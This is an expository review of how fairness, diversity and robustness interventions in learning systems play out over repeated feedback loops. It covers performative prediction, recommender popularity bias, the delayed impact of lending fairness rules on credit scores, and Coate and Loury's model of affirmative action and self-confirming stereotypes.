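# Long-run feedback effects of fairness, robustness and diversity interventions in learning systems

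## How a learning system and its users change each other

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from patterns in past data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers use them to sort job applications. Video and music services use learning systems called recommenders to choose what each user sees first. Because these systems affect people's money, work and attention, designers often make deliberate changes to them, called interventions, to treat groups of people more equally, make a system harder to fool, widen the range of things it shows, or protect its users.

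Designers usually judge an intervention by one-shot evaluation, in which they compare results with and without the change on fixed data, before anyone has responded to it. Once the system is in use, people take the loan, give up applying, click or skip, and the operator trains the next version on what they did. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on these feedback effects in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*. They concluded that fairness rules designed for a single moment often fail to keep a system fair over time, and may even amplify discrimination. In one of their examples, a police department sends more officers to one district, the officers report more incidents there, and the department uses those reports to justify sending more officers. Much of this research uses mathematical models, each built for a single domain, so it is better at showing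 what can happen than how often it does.

### One turn of the loop

Engineers at a video service, for example, start with a log of which videos each user saw and which of those the user watched. They train a model on the log by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its estimates of who will watch what fit the log as closely as possible. Once they deploy the model, it estimates each user's chance of watching each video when the user opens the app, and the service puts the highest-scoring videos at the top of the screen. This ranking determines each video's exposure, which is how often and how prominently users see it.

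Most users then watch something near the top of the list, a few scroll further, and some close the app and don't come back. The service logs these responses, but it can't log how a user would have responded to a video they weren't shown. After a while, the engineers retrain the model, which means fitting it again on the data gathered while the earlier version was in use. Deploying the new version completes one round of a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change people's behaviour or circumstances, and these change the system's later data.

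The feedback loop between a recommender and its users can amplify chance differences. Suppose users like two videos equally, but by luck the first log records 55 views of one and 45 of the other. The model ranks the video with more views first. If the top position draws 80% of views regardless of which video is there, the next 100 views will split 80 to 20, and the retrained model will have far stronger evidence for a difference in taste that doesn't exist. This is one way recommenders develop popularity bias, the tendency to show already popular items more than users' interest warrants.

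Suppose the engineers then reserve the top place for the less-watched video. Its exposure rises at once, so the rule would look successful in a one-shot evaluation. The rule's long-run effect depends on how viewers respond. If they watch the video, the next log contains the evidence that was missing before, and the video may keep its place even after the engineers drop the rule. If they came for something else and skip it, the log fills up with skips and the next model ranks the video lower than ever.

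### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this loop a mathematical form. Write θ for the parameters of a model and z for one piece of data, say a user's viewing history together with the fact that the user clicked. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model θ is on z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that z comes from one fixed distribution D. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model in use, so D becomes D(θ), and the quantity that matters is the average loss of a model on the data it brings about, its performative risk:

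PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data. Engineers who retrain in the usual way attend only to the first. They hold the latest data fixed and fit the best model to it:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Repeated retraining may converge to a stable model. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

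An example from the same paper, recast here as a recommender, illustrates the difference. Half the users are fans of a genre (x = +1) and half are not (x = −1). Without the model's influence, 70% of the fans and 30% of the others would click on a new film. The model predicts a click with probability ½ + θx, and its predictions influence behaviour, so the true probability is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx. If θ starts at 0, repeated retraining moves it to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, converging to 0.25. At that value, the model correctly predicts that 75% of fans and 25% of the others will click. However, the model with the lowest performative risk has θ = 0.333. Retraining doesn't reach it because each step fits the model to behaviour under the current model, without accounting for how people would behave under a different one.

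Retraining is not guaranteed to settle either. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a unique stable model if the loss curves upward strongly enough and the data shift only a little when the model does. The condition is ε < γ/β, where γ measures the curvature of the loss in θ, β measures how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and ε measures how far D(θ) can move per unit of change in θ. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may not converge.

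Retraining on the latest data fails when people do the opposite of what the model predicts, as when drivers crowd onto a road that a traffic app marks as empty. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction exceeds ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data then yields 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and no single stable model exists. They show that stability is still possible with a random choice among the models produced by any "no regret" learning procedure, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds comes to match or beat that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This mixture is stable up to an error that vanishes with more rounds, however people respond. In the example, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest round is enough to make the models approach ½.

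Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in their survey *Performative Prediction* that D(θ) in the basic theory has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data, whether people have lived with it for a day or for ten years. This simplification matters for long-run questions because habits, debts and reputations depend on the past. Some extensions let the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, and the new stability result covers them too.

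### Why a stable model need not be good for users

Stability appeals to an operator because nothing in the data is a reason to change anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, built cases in which the only stable model is the worst model available. In a numerical version of one case, the model is a single number θ, the data it produces are z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, where lower is better. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so an operator who starts at θ = 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and on towards 0. Every step picks the best model for the current data, but the loss on the data each model then produces rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and ends at 0, the highest value any model could give. Perdomo and colleagues had shown earlier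 that stable and optimal models lie near each other when the loss is well behaved, but Miller and colleagues found that the bound on this distance can be too loose to exclude any model. In their regression experiment, retraining came close to the best model when people's response was weak, and made no progress when it was strong.

Self-fulfilling predictions are a second problem. If students are told that they will probably fail an exam, some will stop studying, which lowers their marks and helps make the prediction come true. Miller and colleagues give an example of this kind in which every possible model is stable, so an operator can't use stability to choose between them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that predictions can always be calibrated, however people react to them, and still explain none of the variation in what people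 do. Calibration means, for example, that events given a 50% chance happen half the time. Suppose viewers click half the time on a film that a service gives a 50% chance of being clicked, and always on one it gives a 100% chance. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first is useless as a prediction, and an operator who started with it would see no error to correct.

Even the model with the lowest performative risk may do nothing for users. A model can lower its loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ its replacement, then

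PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data from D. The first term falls when the new model fits present behaviour better. The bracket falls when the new model moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In the film example the optimal θ of 0.333 pushes the click rates out to about 77% and 23%, further from the 70% and 30% that users would have shown if left alone. The loss is lower because people have become more predictable, and nobody asked whether they enjoyed the films.

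Most recommenders also aim at something other than accuracy. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, observe that a recommender may maximise time on a site, while its users presumably came for something they value. If a feedback loop with such a target settles, it settles where time on the site is high. One response is to change what retraining minimises. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a version of retraining that protects under-represented groups through distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst population in a plausible set instead of the average one.

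### Five types of feedback loop

D(θ) covers every way a model can change its data, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change that matter when planning an intervention. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort the loops by the part of the process that a decision alters. They checked the classification against 27 papers and simulated each type of loop in a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. The recommender has one video, recommends it to users whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5, and retrains after each round. In most runs, the first group likes the video more than the second (an average of 0.7 against 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1).

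A *sampling* loop changes who uses the system. For example, speech recognition works worse for people with a foreign accent, so some of them stop using it, and the next version trains on even fewer such voices. In the simulation, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. The second group fell from 504 members to 89 and stayed there. The two groups started almost equal in size, so the loop created this imbalance rather than amplifying an existing one.

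An *individual* loop changes the people themselves, as when a news recommender shifts its readers' political opinions. In simulation, users drifted to the extremes, as those who were already keen became keener and lukewarm users lost interest.

A *feature* loop changes only what the system can observe about a person. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, whether or not that borrower has become more reliable. This loop can help by correcting the system's errors. Pagan and colleagues gave both groups the same true interest but made the service underestimate the second group's by 0.2, and the error shrank to about zero as real viewing data came in.

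In an *ML model* loop (ML stands for machine learning), the system's decisions determine which cases enter the training data. An employer's system, for example, receives data on how well the people hired perform, but never on how the rejected applicants would have performed. The simulated service received viewing data only from users to whom it had recommended the video. Its predictions soon became accurate for the first group but took far longer to become accurate for the second.

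An *outcome* loop changes the event that the model predicts. A bank charges a higher interest rate to a customer it considers risky, which makes default more likely. When recommendations in the simulation raised the chance of a click and their absence lowered it, the service eventually overestimated the first group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the second group's by about the same amount.

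These runs rest on invented starting conditions, and other choices would give other numbers, but they do show that feedback can create a bias, deepen it or remove it. Real systems also mix the types of feedback, and lending can set off all five at once. Several types have a strategic variant, which Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, in which people act to get a better decision. A student who learns more mathematics to meet an admission rule has changed as a person, while one who only practises the test format has changed a feature, though the college sees the same higher score in both cases.

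### Measuring fairness and diversity

Judging whether an intervention worked requires a measure of what it was meant to improve. Two fairness criteria recur in this field. Both fit the simple set-up that Baumann (2025) describes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, in which a model predicts an outcome Y, such as repayment, for each person, and the decision-maker selects everyone whose prediction exceeds a threshold. S = 1 means that the person is selected, and A is the person's group.

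Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in each group, so P(S = 1 | A = a) is the same for every a.

- A bank approves 40 of 100 applicants from group 1 and 20 of 50 from group 2. Both rates are 40%, and parity holds.
- If it approves only 10 of the 50, the rates are 40% and 20%, and parity fails.

Equal opportunity requires the same selection rate in every group among the people who would succeed, so P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every a.

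- Of the same applicants, 60 in group 1 and 20 in group 2 would repay. The bank approves 45 of those 60 and 15 of those 20, which is 75% each, and the criterion holds.
- If it approves only 10 of the 20, the rates are 75% and 50%, and the criterion fails.

The two criteria can conflict. A bank that approved only those 45 and 15 applicants would satisfy equal opportunity, but its overall approval rates would differ, at 45% and 30%. Equal opportunity is also harder to check in practice, because a bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Neither criterion covers what happens to anyone after the decision.

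For recommenders, the usual concern is diversity, which can mean two things. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, and collective diversity is how evenly total consumption is spread across all items.

- In week one each listener plays a different song four times. Individual diversity is as low as it can be, and collective diversity is at its maximum, with four plays for every song.
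- In week two all four listeners play songs 1 and 2 twice each. Every listener now hears more variety, but the totals are 8, 8, 0 and 0.

A service can broaden each user's listening while narrowing the culture as a whole. A report of "more diversity" therefore means little unless we know which kind of diversity was measured.

The Gini index measures the collective kind. It is the average difference in plays between all pairs of items, counting each item's pairing with itself, divided by twice the mean number of plays. With n items and xᵢ plays for item i, G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean). It is 0 when all items have equal shares and approaches 1 when one item among very many has all the plays.

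- Week one, with 4, 4, 4 and 4 plays, gives G = 0.
- Week two, with 8, 8, 0 and 0, gives G = 64/128 = 0.5.

Gini values from different studies may not be comparable, because leaving out the songs nobody played changes the index. In week two, that would leave two songs with 8 plays each, and the index would drop to 0.

### Two baselines and three outcomes

Measuring an intervention's effect over time also requires choosing a baseline. One can compare the system after many rounds with the same system at the start, or with what it would have become over the same rounds without the intervention. These comparisons can disagree because the system would have changed anyway.

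The invented figures below show the percentage of plays that go to little-known artists on four music services. Each service started at 20%, introduced the same intervention, and rose to 25% in the first week. The later columns show the percentage after ten rounds of retraining.

| Service | Start | First week | Later, without intervention | Later, with intervention | Compared with start | Compared with no intervention | Outcome |
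|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 12 | 24 | +4 | +12 | Lasting effect |
| B | 20 | 25 | 12 | 16 | −4 | +4 | Partial effect |
| C | 20 | 25 | 12 | 9 | −11 | −3 | Reversal |
| D | 20 | 25 | 28 | 24 | +4 | −4 | Reversal |

An intervention has a lasting effect if its benefit, compared with the system without it, persists through repeated use. It has a partial effect if the original problem still grows, but more slowly than it would have without the intervention. A partial effect is also a persistent benefit, but it has a separate name to make clear that the problem remains. A reversal means that, after repeated use, the outcome the intervention was meant to improve is worse than it would have been without it.

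On services B and D, the change since the start gives a misleading picture of the intervention's effect. A critic who looked only at the decline of little-known artists on B would blame the intervention, even though it helped them. On D, these artists have gained ground and the operator could publish a rising curve, but they would have gained twice as much without the intervention.

Nobody can observe the same service both with and without a change, so researchers have to fill in the missing column from a mathematical model, a simulation or a comparison group. Even a randomised comparison of two versions can mislead if both add to the same training data. With any of these methods, the system without the intervention has to go through the same rounds of response and retraining. If researchers froze it in its first-day state, they would be using the "start" column in place of the "without"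 column, and service D would wrongly appear to be a success.

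## Equal lending rates and borrowers' credit scores

The standard example of a fairness rule with delayed effects is a requirement that a bank lend to two groups at the same rate. The poorer group immediately gets more loans. Some of the extra borrowers repay and improve their credit scores, others default and damage theirs, and the bank sees the new scores when these borrowers next apply. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when the gains outweigh the losses. They compared the poorer group's average score after the loans with its average before them and with the average it would have had if the bank had only maximised profit.

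### One round of lending

The model has a disadvantaged group A and a better-off group B. Three functions of the credit score x describe what happens to a group in one round:

- π(x), the score distribution, is the share of the group with score x.
- τ(x), the selection policy, is the probability that the bank lends to a member with score x.
- Δ(x) is the expected change in score of a borrower who starts at x.

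The change in the group's mean score is the sum of their products:

Δμ = Σₓ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

People who get no loan add nothing to the sum, because the model leaves their scores unchanged.

Let ρ(x) be the chance that someone with score x repays. In their experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed that repayment adds 75 points to the score and default subtracts 150, so the expected change in score is Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150. A loan therefore raises the borrower's score on average only if ρ is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, its expected profit is proportional to ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4, so a profit-maximising bank lends only when ρ is above 80%. It turns away people whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, even though a loan would raise their scores on average.

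Liu and colleagues assume more generally that any loan with a positive expected profit for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. They reason that the bank has more cause for caution than the applicant, because it loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults and earns only the interest when the borrower repays. Under this assumption, a bank that only maximises profit cannot lower a group's average score, because it lends only where the expected score change Δ(x) is positive, so no term in the sum is negative. This guarantee applies only to averages, and an individual borrower who defaults still loses 150 points.

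### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank lends to group A in order of score, highest first, until it has lent to a share β of the group. For a given number of loans, this order produces both the highest profit and the highest average score, as long as both rise with the score. The outcome curve plots the group's mean score change against β.

The slope of the curve at β equals Δ at the current cut-off score, because when the bank lends to slightly more people, it adds borrowers at that score. As β grows, the cut-off falls, and so does the expected score change of the next borrower. The slope can therefore only decrease, which makes the curve concave. With the numbers above, the curve rises from zero, peaks where the next borrower has a two-thirds chance of repaying, and then falls.

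The table shows the curve for an invented group of 100 people, with 20 in each of five score bands. One unit of profit is what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

| Share of group with loans | Repayment chance in the band just added | Average score change in that band | Mean score change of whole group | Bank's profit from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 | 0 |
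| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +9.0 | −20 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +1.5 | −50 |
| 100% | 40% | −60.0 | −10.5 | −90 |

A bank that only maximises profit lends to 20% of the group, which raises the group's average credit score by 10.5 points. The average rises by more than that if the bank lends to between 20% and 50%, and it rises most at 40%. Between 50% and 82.5% the average still rises, but by less than 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, and it also occurs if the bank lends to less than 20%. Above 82.5% the average falls, which they call active harm.

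Relative harm is a reversal, like the one on service D in the earlier table.

### Where the fairness rules lead the bank

Under demographic parity, the bank chooses the most profitable lending rate that is the same for both groups. It raises the rate as long as its profit on the next borrowers in group B exceeds its loss on the next borrowers in group A, with both weighted by group size.

Suppose 90% of group B have a 95% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a parity rule, the bank lends to 90% of B and 20% of group A from the table. If the groups are equally large, parity brings both rates to 40%. That is the best rate for A, though many good borrowers in B lose their loans. If A is 18% of the population, the losses on A matter little to the bank, and it lends to 90% of both groups. Group A's average score then falls by 4.5 points. Liu and colleagues proved a general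 version: if lending to A at B's usual rate would lower A's average score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough minority.

Equal opportunity concerns only the people who would repay, and this can make it the more cautious rule. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which demographic parity lowers group A's average score while equal opportunity raises it. It requires three conditions:

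- The two groups' score distributions have the same shape, but A's lies lower.
- The chance of repayment rises in a straight line with the score.
- Lending to everyone above A's own average would raise the group's mean score.

Parity and equal opportunity then have opposite effects on group A's scores over a range of sizes for A. In the same case, equal opportunity improves A's scores wherever parity does.

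No such ranking holds in general. In the invented example where group A makes up 18% of the population, a bank under equal opportunity would lend to about 91% of A, slightly more than under parity, and would lower A's average credit score by 5.4 points.

Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the group it is supposed to help. In a hypothetical case, 30% of group A have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance, while half of group B have a 90% chance and half have a 70% chance. A profit-maximising bank lends to 30% of A and 50% of B, which reaches 89% of the people in A who would repay but only 56% of those in B. If the groups are equally large, the most profitable way to equalise the shares of repayers who get loans is to cut lending in A to about 19%. Liu and colleagues trace this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity can't produce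 it, because it never leads the bank to lend less to the group that started with the lower lending rate.

A bank can also follow either rule loosely, accepting a penalty for any remaining difference between groups. As the penalty grows, its lending rates move from the profit-maximising ones towards those of the strict rule, so a loose rule may keep lending in the range where extra lending helps. Liu and colleagues consider dropping the comparison between groups and maximising A's expected score directly, within a limit on lost profit. For the group in the table, that would mean lending to 40% at a cost of 10 units.

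### The experiment with credit scores from 2003

To see which of these cases was realistic, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers, who made up 18% and 82% of the modelled population. A person counted as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers took each group's score distribution and its repayment rate at each score from the data, but chose the 75-point gain, the 150-point loss and the bank's costs themselves.

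When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity caused active harm by lowering the expected average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation changed this group's expected average score by similar amounts, and neither lowered it.

When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies caused active harm. At that ratio, the bank lends only to people with a repayment chance above 91%, so it turns away many applicants who would benefit from a loan, and a rule that increases lending has more room to help. Whether demographic parity lowered scores therefore depended on the bank's costs, which credit records do not contain.

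### Costly refusals and mistaken scores

In the model, a refusal has no effect on the applicant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real refusal can lower a credit score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. A refusal can also do other damage, for example if the applicant turns to a more expensive lender and falls behind on the payments.

Suppose that each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 15 points on average. In the group from the table, a profit-maximising bank would lower the average score by 1.5 points, because it turns away 80% of the group. Lending to 40% or 60% would raise the average by 3 points. Lending to 90% would lower it by 6, so extreme overlending would still be worse than no rule. Liu and colleagues show that their results still hold when refusals lower scores, if profit maximisation doesn't reduce the group's average. This example fails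 that condition, so the guarantee for the profit-maximising bank no longer holds.

The model also holds the pool of applicants fixed. Dankloff, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, objects that people may stop applying to a lender they consider unfair.

Mistakes in the scores can strengthen the case for a fairness rule. Suppose the bank underestimates every repayment chance in group A by 15 percentage points. It then rates the best borrowers at 75% instead of 90% and, if it only maximises profit, lends to nobody in the group. The group's average gain drops from 10.5 points to zero, and any lending rate up to 82.5% is better for the group than the bank's own choice. Without the mistake, only rates between 20% and 50% would be better.

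The same mistake makes the bank more cautious when it follows a fairness rule. If the groups are the same size, it would lend to 20% of each under demographic parity instead of 40%, which makes overlending less likely. Liu and colleagues proved that underestimating a group reduces lending to it under profit maximisation and demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if a further condition holds. The argument does not hold if the bank overestimates a group, because it then already lends too much and a rule that adds loans does more harm.

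### Many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues studied a single round, partly because they expected changes in the wider economy to outweigh the bank's influence over longer periods. D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated the same problem over many rounds. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) describes a 100-step run in which borrowers could reapply and each repayment or default changed their group's average score.

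The bank that followed equal opportunity sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank did. The group received many more loans, but its scores fell further behind the other group's than under profit maximisation. This is a lasting effect on access to loans but a reversal for credit scores, and Srinivasan leaves open which matters more for the group's welfare. Equal opportunity did no such damage in the experiment with the 2003 scores, although the theory of Liu and colleagues had allowed for it.

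A second problem in the simulation was that the bank approved different shares of the two groups' creditworthy applicants over the whole run, even though it met the equal opportunity criterion at every step. Suppose a bank approves 50% of the creditworthy applicants in each group in one year and 90% in the next. Group 1 has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group 2 has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the bank approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in group 1 and 60% in group 2. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

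D'Amour and colleagues also simulated college admissions and the allocation of attention, and concluded that analyzing a single step gives an incomplete picture in all three settings. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes the admissions problem as one in which a college announces a cut-off grade and students can pay for private tuition to reach it. The cost rises with the distance between the cut-off and a student's true merit, so the college can set a cut-off that one group can afford to reach and another can't. In the attention problem, an authority divides limited resources, such as police patrols, among several places.

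Sun, Cuesta-Infante and Veeramachaneni (2022), in *The Backfire Effects of Fairness Constraints*, examined how repeated lending depends on the rewards and penalties for borrowers. If repayment adds X₊ points and default costs X₋, a loan raises a person's expected chance of repaying next time only when the present chance exceeds

q = X₋ / (X₊ + X₋)

If borrowers gain 75 points for repaying and lose 150 for defaulting, q is two-thirds, as in the model of Liu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues call this setting harsh. They compared it with a neutral setting, in which the gain and loss are both 75 and q is one-half, and a forgiving one, in which the gain is 150, the loss is 75 and q is one-third. In all three settings, their bank breaks even on borrowers with a 50% chance of repaying. In the harsh setting, it therefore profits from lending to people whose chance of repaying is between 50% and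 67%, although their scores fall on average. This violates the assumption of Liu and colleagues, so even pure profit maximisation can lower a group's scores.

Sun and colleagues say that a policy backfires if the disparity between groups is at least as large at the end as at the start. They define disparity as the difference between the two groups' changes since the start. This definition has two weaknesses. Disparity begins at zero and can't be negative, so every policy meets the condition. It also increases when the poorer group catches up, just as it does when that group falls behind. The comparison between policies is more useful than the label, but it depends heavily on the measure. These are the disparities in repayment chance in the forgiving setting:

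| Measure of each group's change | Profit maximisation | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Median | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.008 |

Demographic parity has the smallest disparity when measured by the mean and the largest when measured by the median. The last column isn't comparable with the earlier results, because Sun and colleagues define equal opportunity as equal lending rates among people who would default, while Liu and colleagues use people who would repay.

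Under all three policies, repayment chances within each group moved towards the extremes. Borrowers who repay keep qualifying for loans and improve further. Those who default can drop below the cut-off, and since a refusal changes nothing in this model, they then cannot improve while the cut-off stays the same.

### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

*FairSense* (2025) varied the assumptions more widely, simulating lending to Black and white applicants under 768 combinations of the bank's policy, its costs and the score changes after repayment or default. The choice between profit maximisation and equal opportunity explained about 77% of the variation in how far the gap in approval rates widened, and the gap widened less under profit maximisation. The number of points lost on default explained only 1.4%. This makes the result less dependent on one guess about score changes, but the study judged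 equal opportunity by the gap in approval rates, which that rule doesn't aim to close.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by including the bank's later profits. They studied a fairness objective that improves the position of the worst-off group without lowering any group's acceptance rate. To meet it, the bank lends to some people just below its break-even point and loses a little money at first. Those who repay come back as better customers, and the bank can later refuse those who default.

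In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation with credit-score data, giving fairness only a small weight was a poor choice, because some larger weight did at least as well on both profit and fairness after people's scores had changed, and better on one of them. This agrees with the rising part of the outcome curve, where moderate extra lending helps borrowers. However, when they measured the bank's performance by the accuracy of its decisions, some of its gains came from borrowers becoming less likely to repay, so a better result for the bank is not evidence that its customers are better off.

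In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US income data. Members of a group applied for loans more often if the group was wealthier or the bank had recently approved more of the group's applications. Defaulting left a borrower's wealth unchanged, so loans could not make anyone poorer and the simulation could not produce the harm that Liu and colleagues described.

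A gap between the groups persisted. Under the version of equal opportunity that penalised differences in approval among creditworthy applicants, the bank soon met the criterion, and the penalty stopped influencing its decisions. Men started out wealthier, applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The final wealth gap was 1,087, against 1,181 under pure profit maximisation. Palit and colleagues regard this as the delayed harm described in the earlier studies. It is better described as a partial reduction in the gap at most, since the gap was slightly smaller than without the rule and the difference is within the variation between runs. Two other versions of equal opportunity ended with smaller gaps on average, but their results varied greatly between runs. When the bank had to limit the wealth gap directly, the gap shrank to about 47 and the bank kept two-thirds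 of the maximum profit.

None of these studies followed real borrowers through a change in a bank's lending rule. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) draws on US mortgage data, but it too simulates the effects of its interventions. Better evidence is scarce, according to Palit and colleagues, because credit datasets record applicants at one moment under one lending rule and so can't show how people would respond to another. They add that a live experiment would have to use rules that researchers expect to harm a protected group, which would be hard to defend ethically and could conflict with fair-lending law.

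A bank's own loan records can't fill the gap either. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that equal opportunity always appears satisfied in data on approved applicants alone. In such data, the approval rate among those who repaid is 100% in both groups, however many good borrowers the bank turned away.

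## Hiring and admission rules and the incentive to become qualified

In the lending models, borrowers' scores change after a loan, but borrowers do nothing to prepare before they apply. Job seekers and students often train or study first. This takes time and money, and they are more willing to do it if it improves their chances. A rule about whom to hire or admit therefore also changes the reward for becoming qualified.

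In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) asked whether affirmative action could make itself unnecessary. They modelled it as a quota that requires employers to give good jobs to members of two groups at the same rate, which amounts to demographic parity. If the quota leads employers to think better of the disadvantaged group, the gains will last after the government drops it; otherwise they will end with the quota.

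### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In Coate and Loury's model, workers first decide whether to invest in becoming qualified. An employer then sees each worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker is qualified. All workers want the good job, and the employer wants to give it only to qualified ones.

When a test result is unclear, the employer relies on a belief about the worker's group. A pessimistic employer sets a stricter standard for that group, so its members gain less by investing in qualifications, fewer of them invest, and the belief turns out to be correct. This can happen even if the groups start out identical. No single employer can change this outcome, because workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet.

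The following numbers adapt one of Coate and Loury's examples:

- The good job is worth $70,000 more to a worker than the ordinary one. The cost of qualifying varies evenly across workers, from nothing to $100,000.
- Qualified workers pass the test 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30% of the time. Unqualified workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20% of the time.
- An employer gains 2 units from a qualified worker in the good job and loses 3 from an unqualified one. It therefore accepts workers with an unclear result only if at least half of their group is qualified.
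- Group W makes up 95% of workers and group B the other 5%.

Employers believe 56% of W workers are qualified, so they accept those with unclear results. They believe only 49% of B workers are qualified, so they accept only those who pass. Both beliefs are correct, as the first two columns of the table show.

| | W workers | B workers without quota | B workers with quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good job if qualified | 100% | 70% | 100% |
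| Chance of the good job if unqualified | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| Value of becoming qualified | $56,000 | $49,000 | $44,000 |
| Share who qualify | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Share who get the good job | 65% | 34% | 65% |

The quota forces employers to make the figures in the last row equal for the two groups. Turning away W workers would be expensive because there are so many of them, so employers accept more B workers instead. They accept every B worker with an unclear result and, since that isn't enough, some who failed.

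Suppose a B worker would have to pay $46,000 to qualify. Without the quota, qualifying raises the worker's chance of getting the job from 0 to 70%, which is worth $49,000, so the worker invests. With the quota, qualifying raises that chance from 37% to 100%, which is worth only $44,000, so the worker does not invest. As employers and workers adjust to each other, the share of B workers who qualify falls from 49% to 48%, and eventually to 44%.

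Coate and Loury call the result a patronizing equilibrium. While the quota lasts, B workers get almost twice as many good jobs as they would without it, but fewer of them are qualified. If the government dropped the quota, employers would go back to their old standard.

### When a quota works

Small changes to the example give the opposite result. Suppose the good job is worth $60,000, and an employer gains 9 units from a qualified worker and loses 10 from an unqualified one. Without a quota, 48% of W workers and 42% of B workers qualify. Under the quota, the share of B workers who qualify rises to 43% in the first round. At that level employers would voluntarily accept B workers with unclear results, so the government could drop the quota and the share would still rise to 48%.

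The two examples differ in how strongly workers respond to a change in the standard. Coate and Loury proved that a quota must eliminate the stereotype if a lower standard always increases the share of a group that gets good jobs, even after the group has adjusted its investment. Equal hiring rates then require equal standards, which lead to equal investment. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a quota works if the test is a poor guide to who has invested, or if the average worker's cost of investing exceeds the greatest possible benefit. The average cost is $50,000 in both examples, and the greatest possible benefit from investing is $56,000 in the first and $48,000 in the second.

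A quota can also widen a skill gap that stereotypes did not cause. If worse schools make it harder for B workers to become qualified, and standards are already lenient, even a modest preference for these workers can reduce the share who become qualified.

A simpler remedy is to judge everyone by the same standard. In the first example, an employer who couldn't see group membership would accept everyone with an unclear result, and B workers would then qualify at the same rate as W workers. Coate and Loury set this option aside because a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees. That may be less difficult if the employer uses a program that records its inputs.

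Coate and Loury generally preferred paying disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting good jobs. In the first example, a bonus of $2,000 would raise the share of B workers who qualify to just over 50%, and employers would start to accept unclear results. The share would then rise to 56% and stay there after the bonus ended. Paying employers to hire B workers is riskier because, like a quota, it gives them a reason to lower their standards. But a bonus for workers fails if employers hire nobody from the group, because it can't motivate people who have no chance of getting it. Coate and Loury thought affirmative action might be the only way to make progress in that case.

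### When acceptance itself changes people

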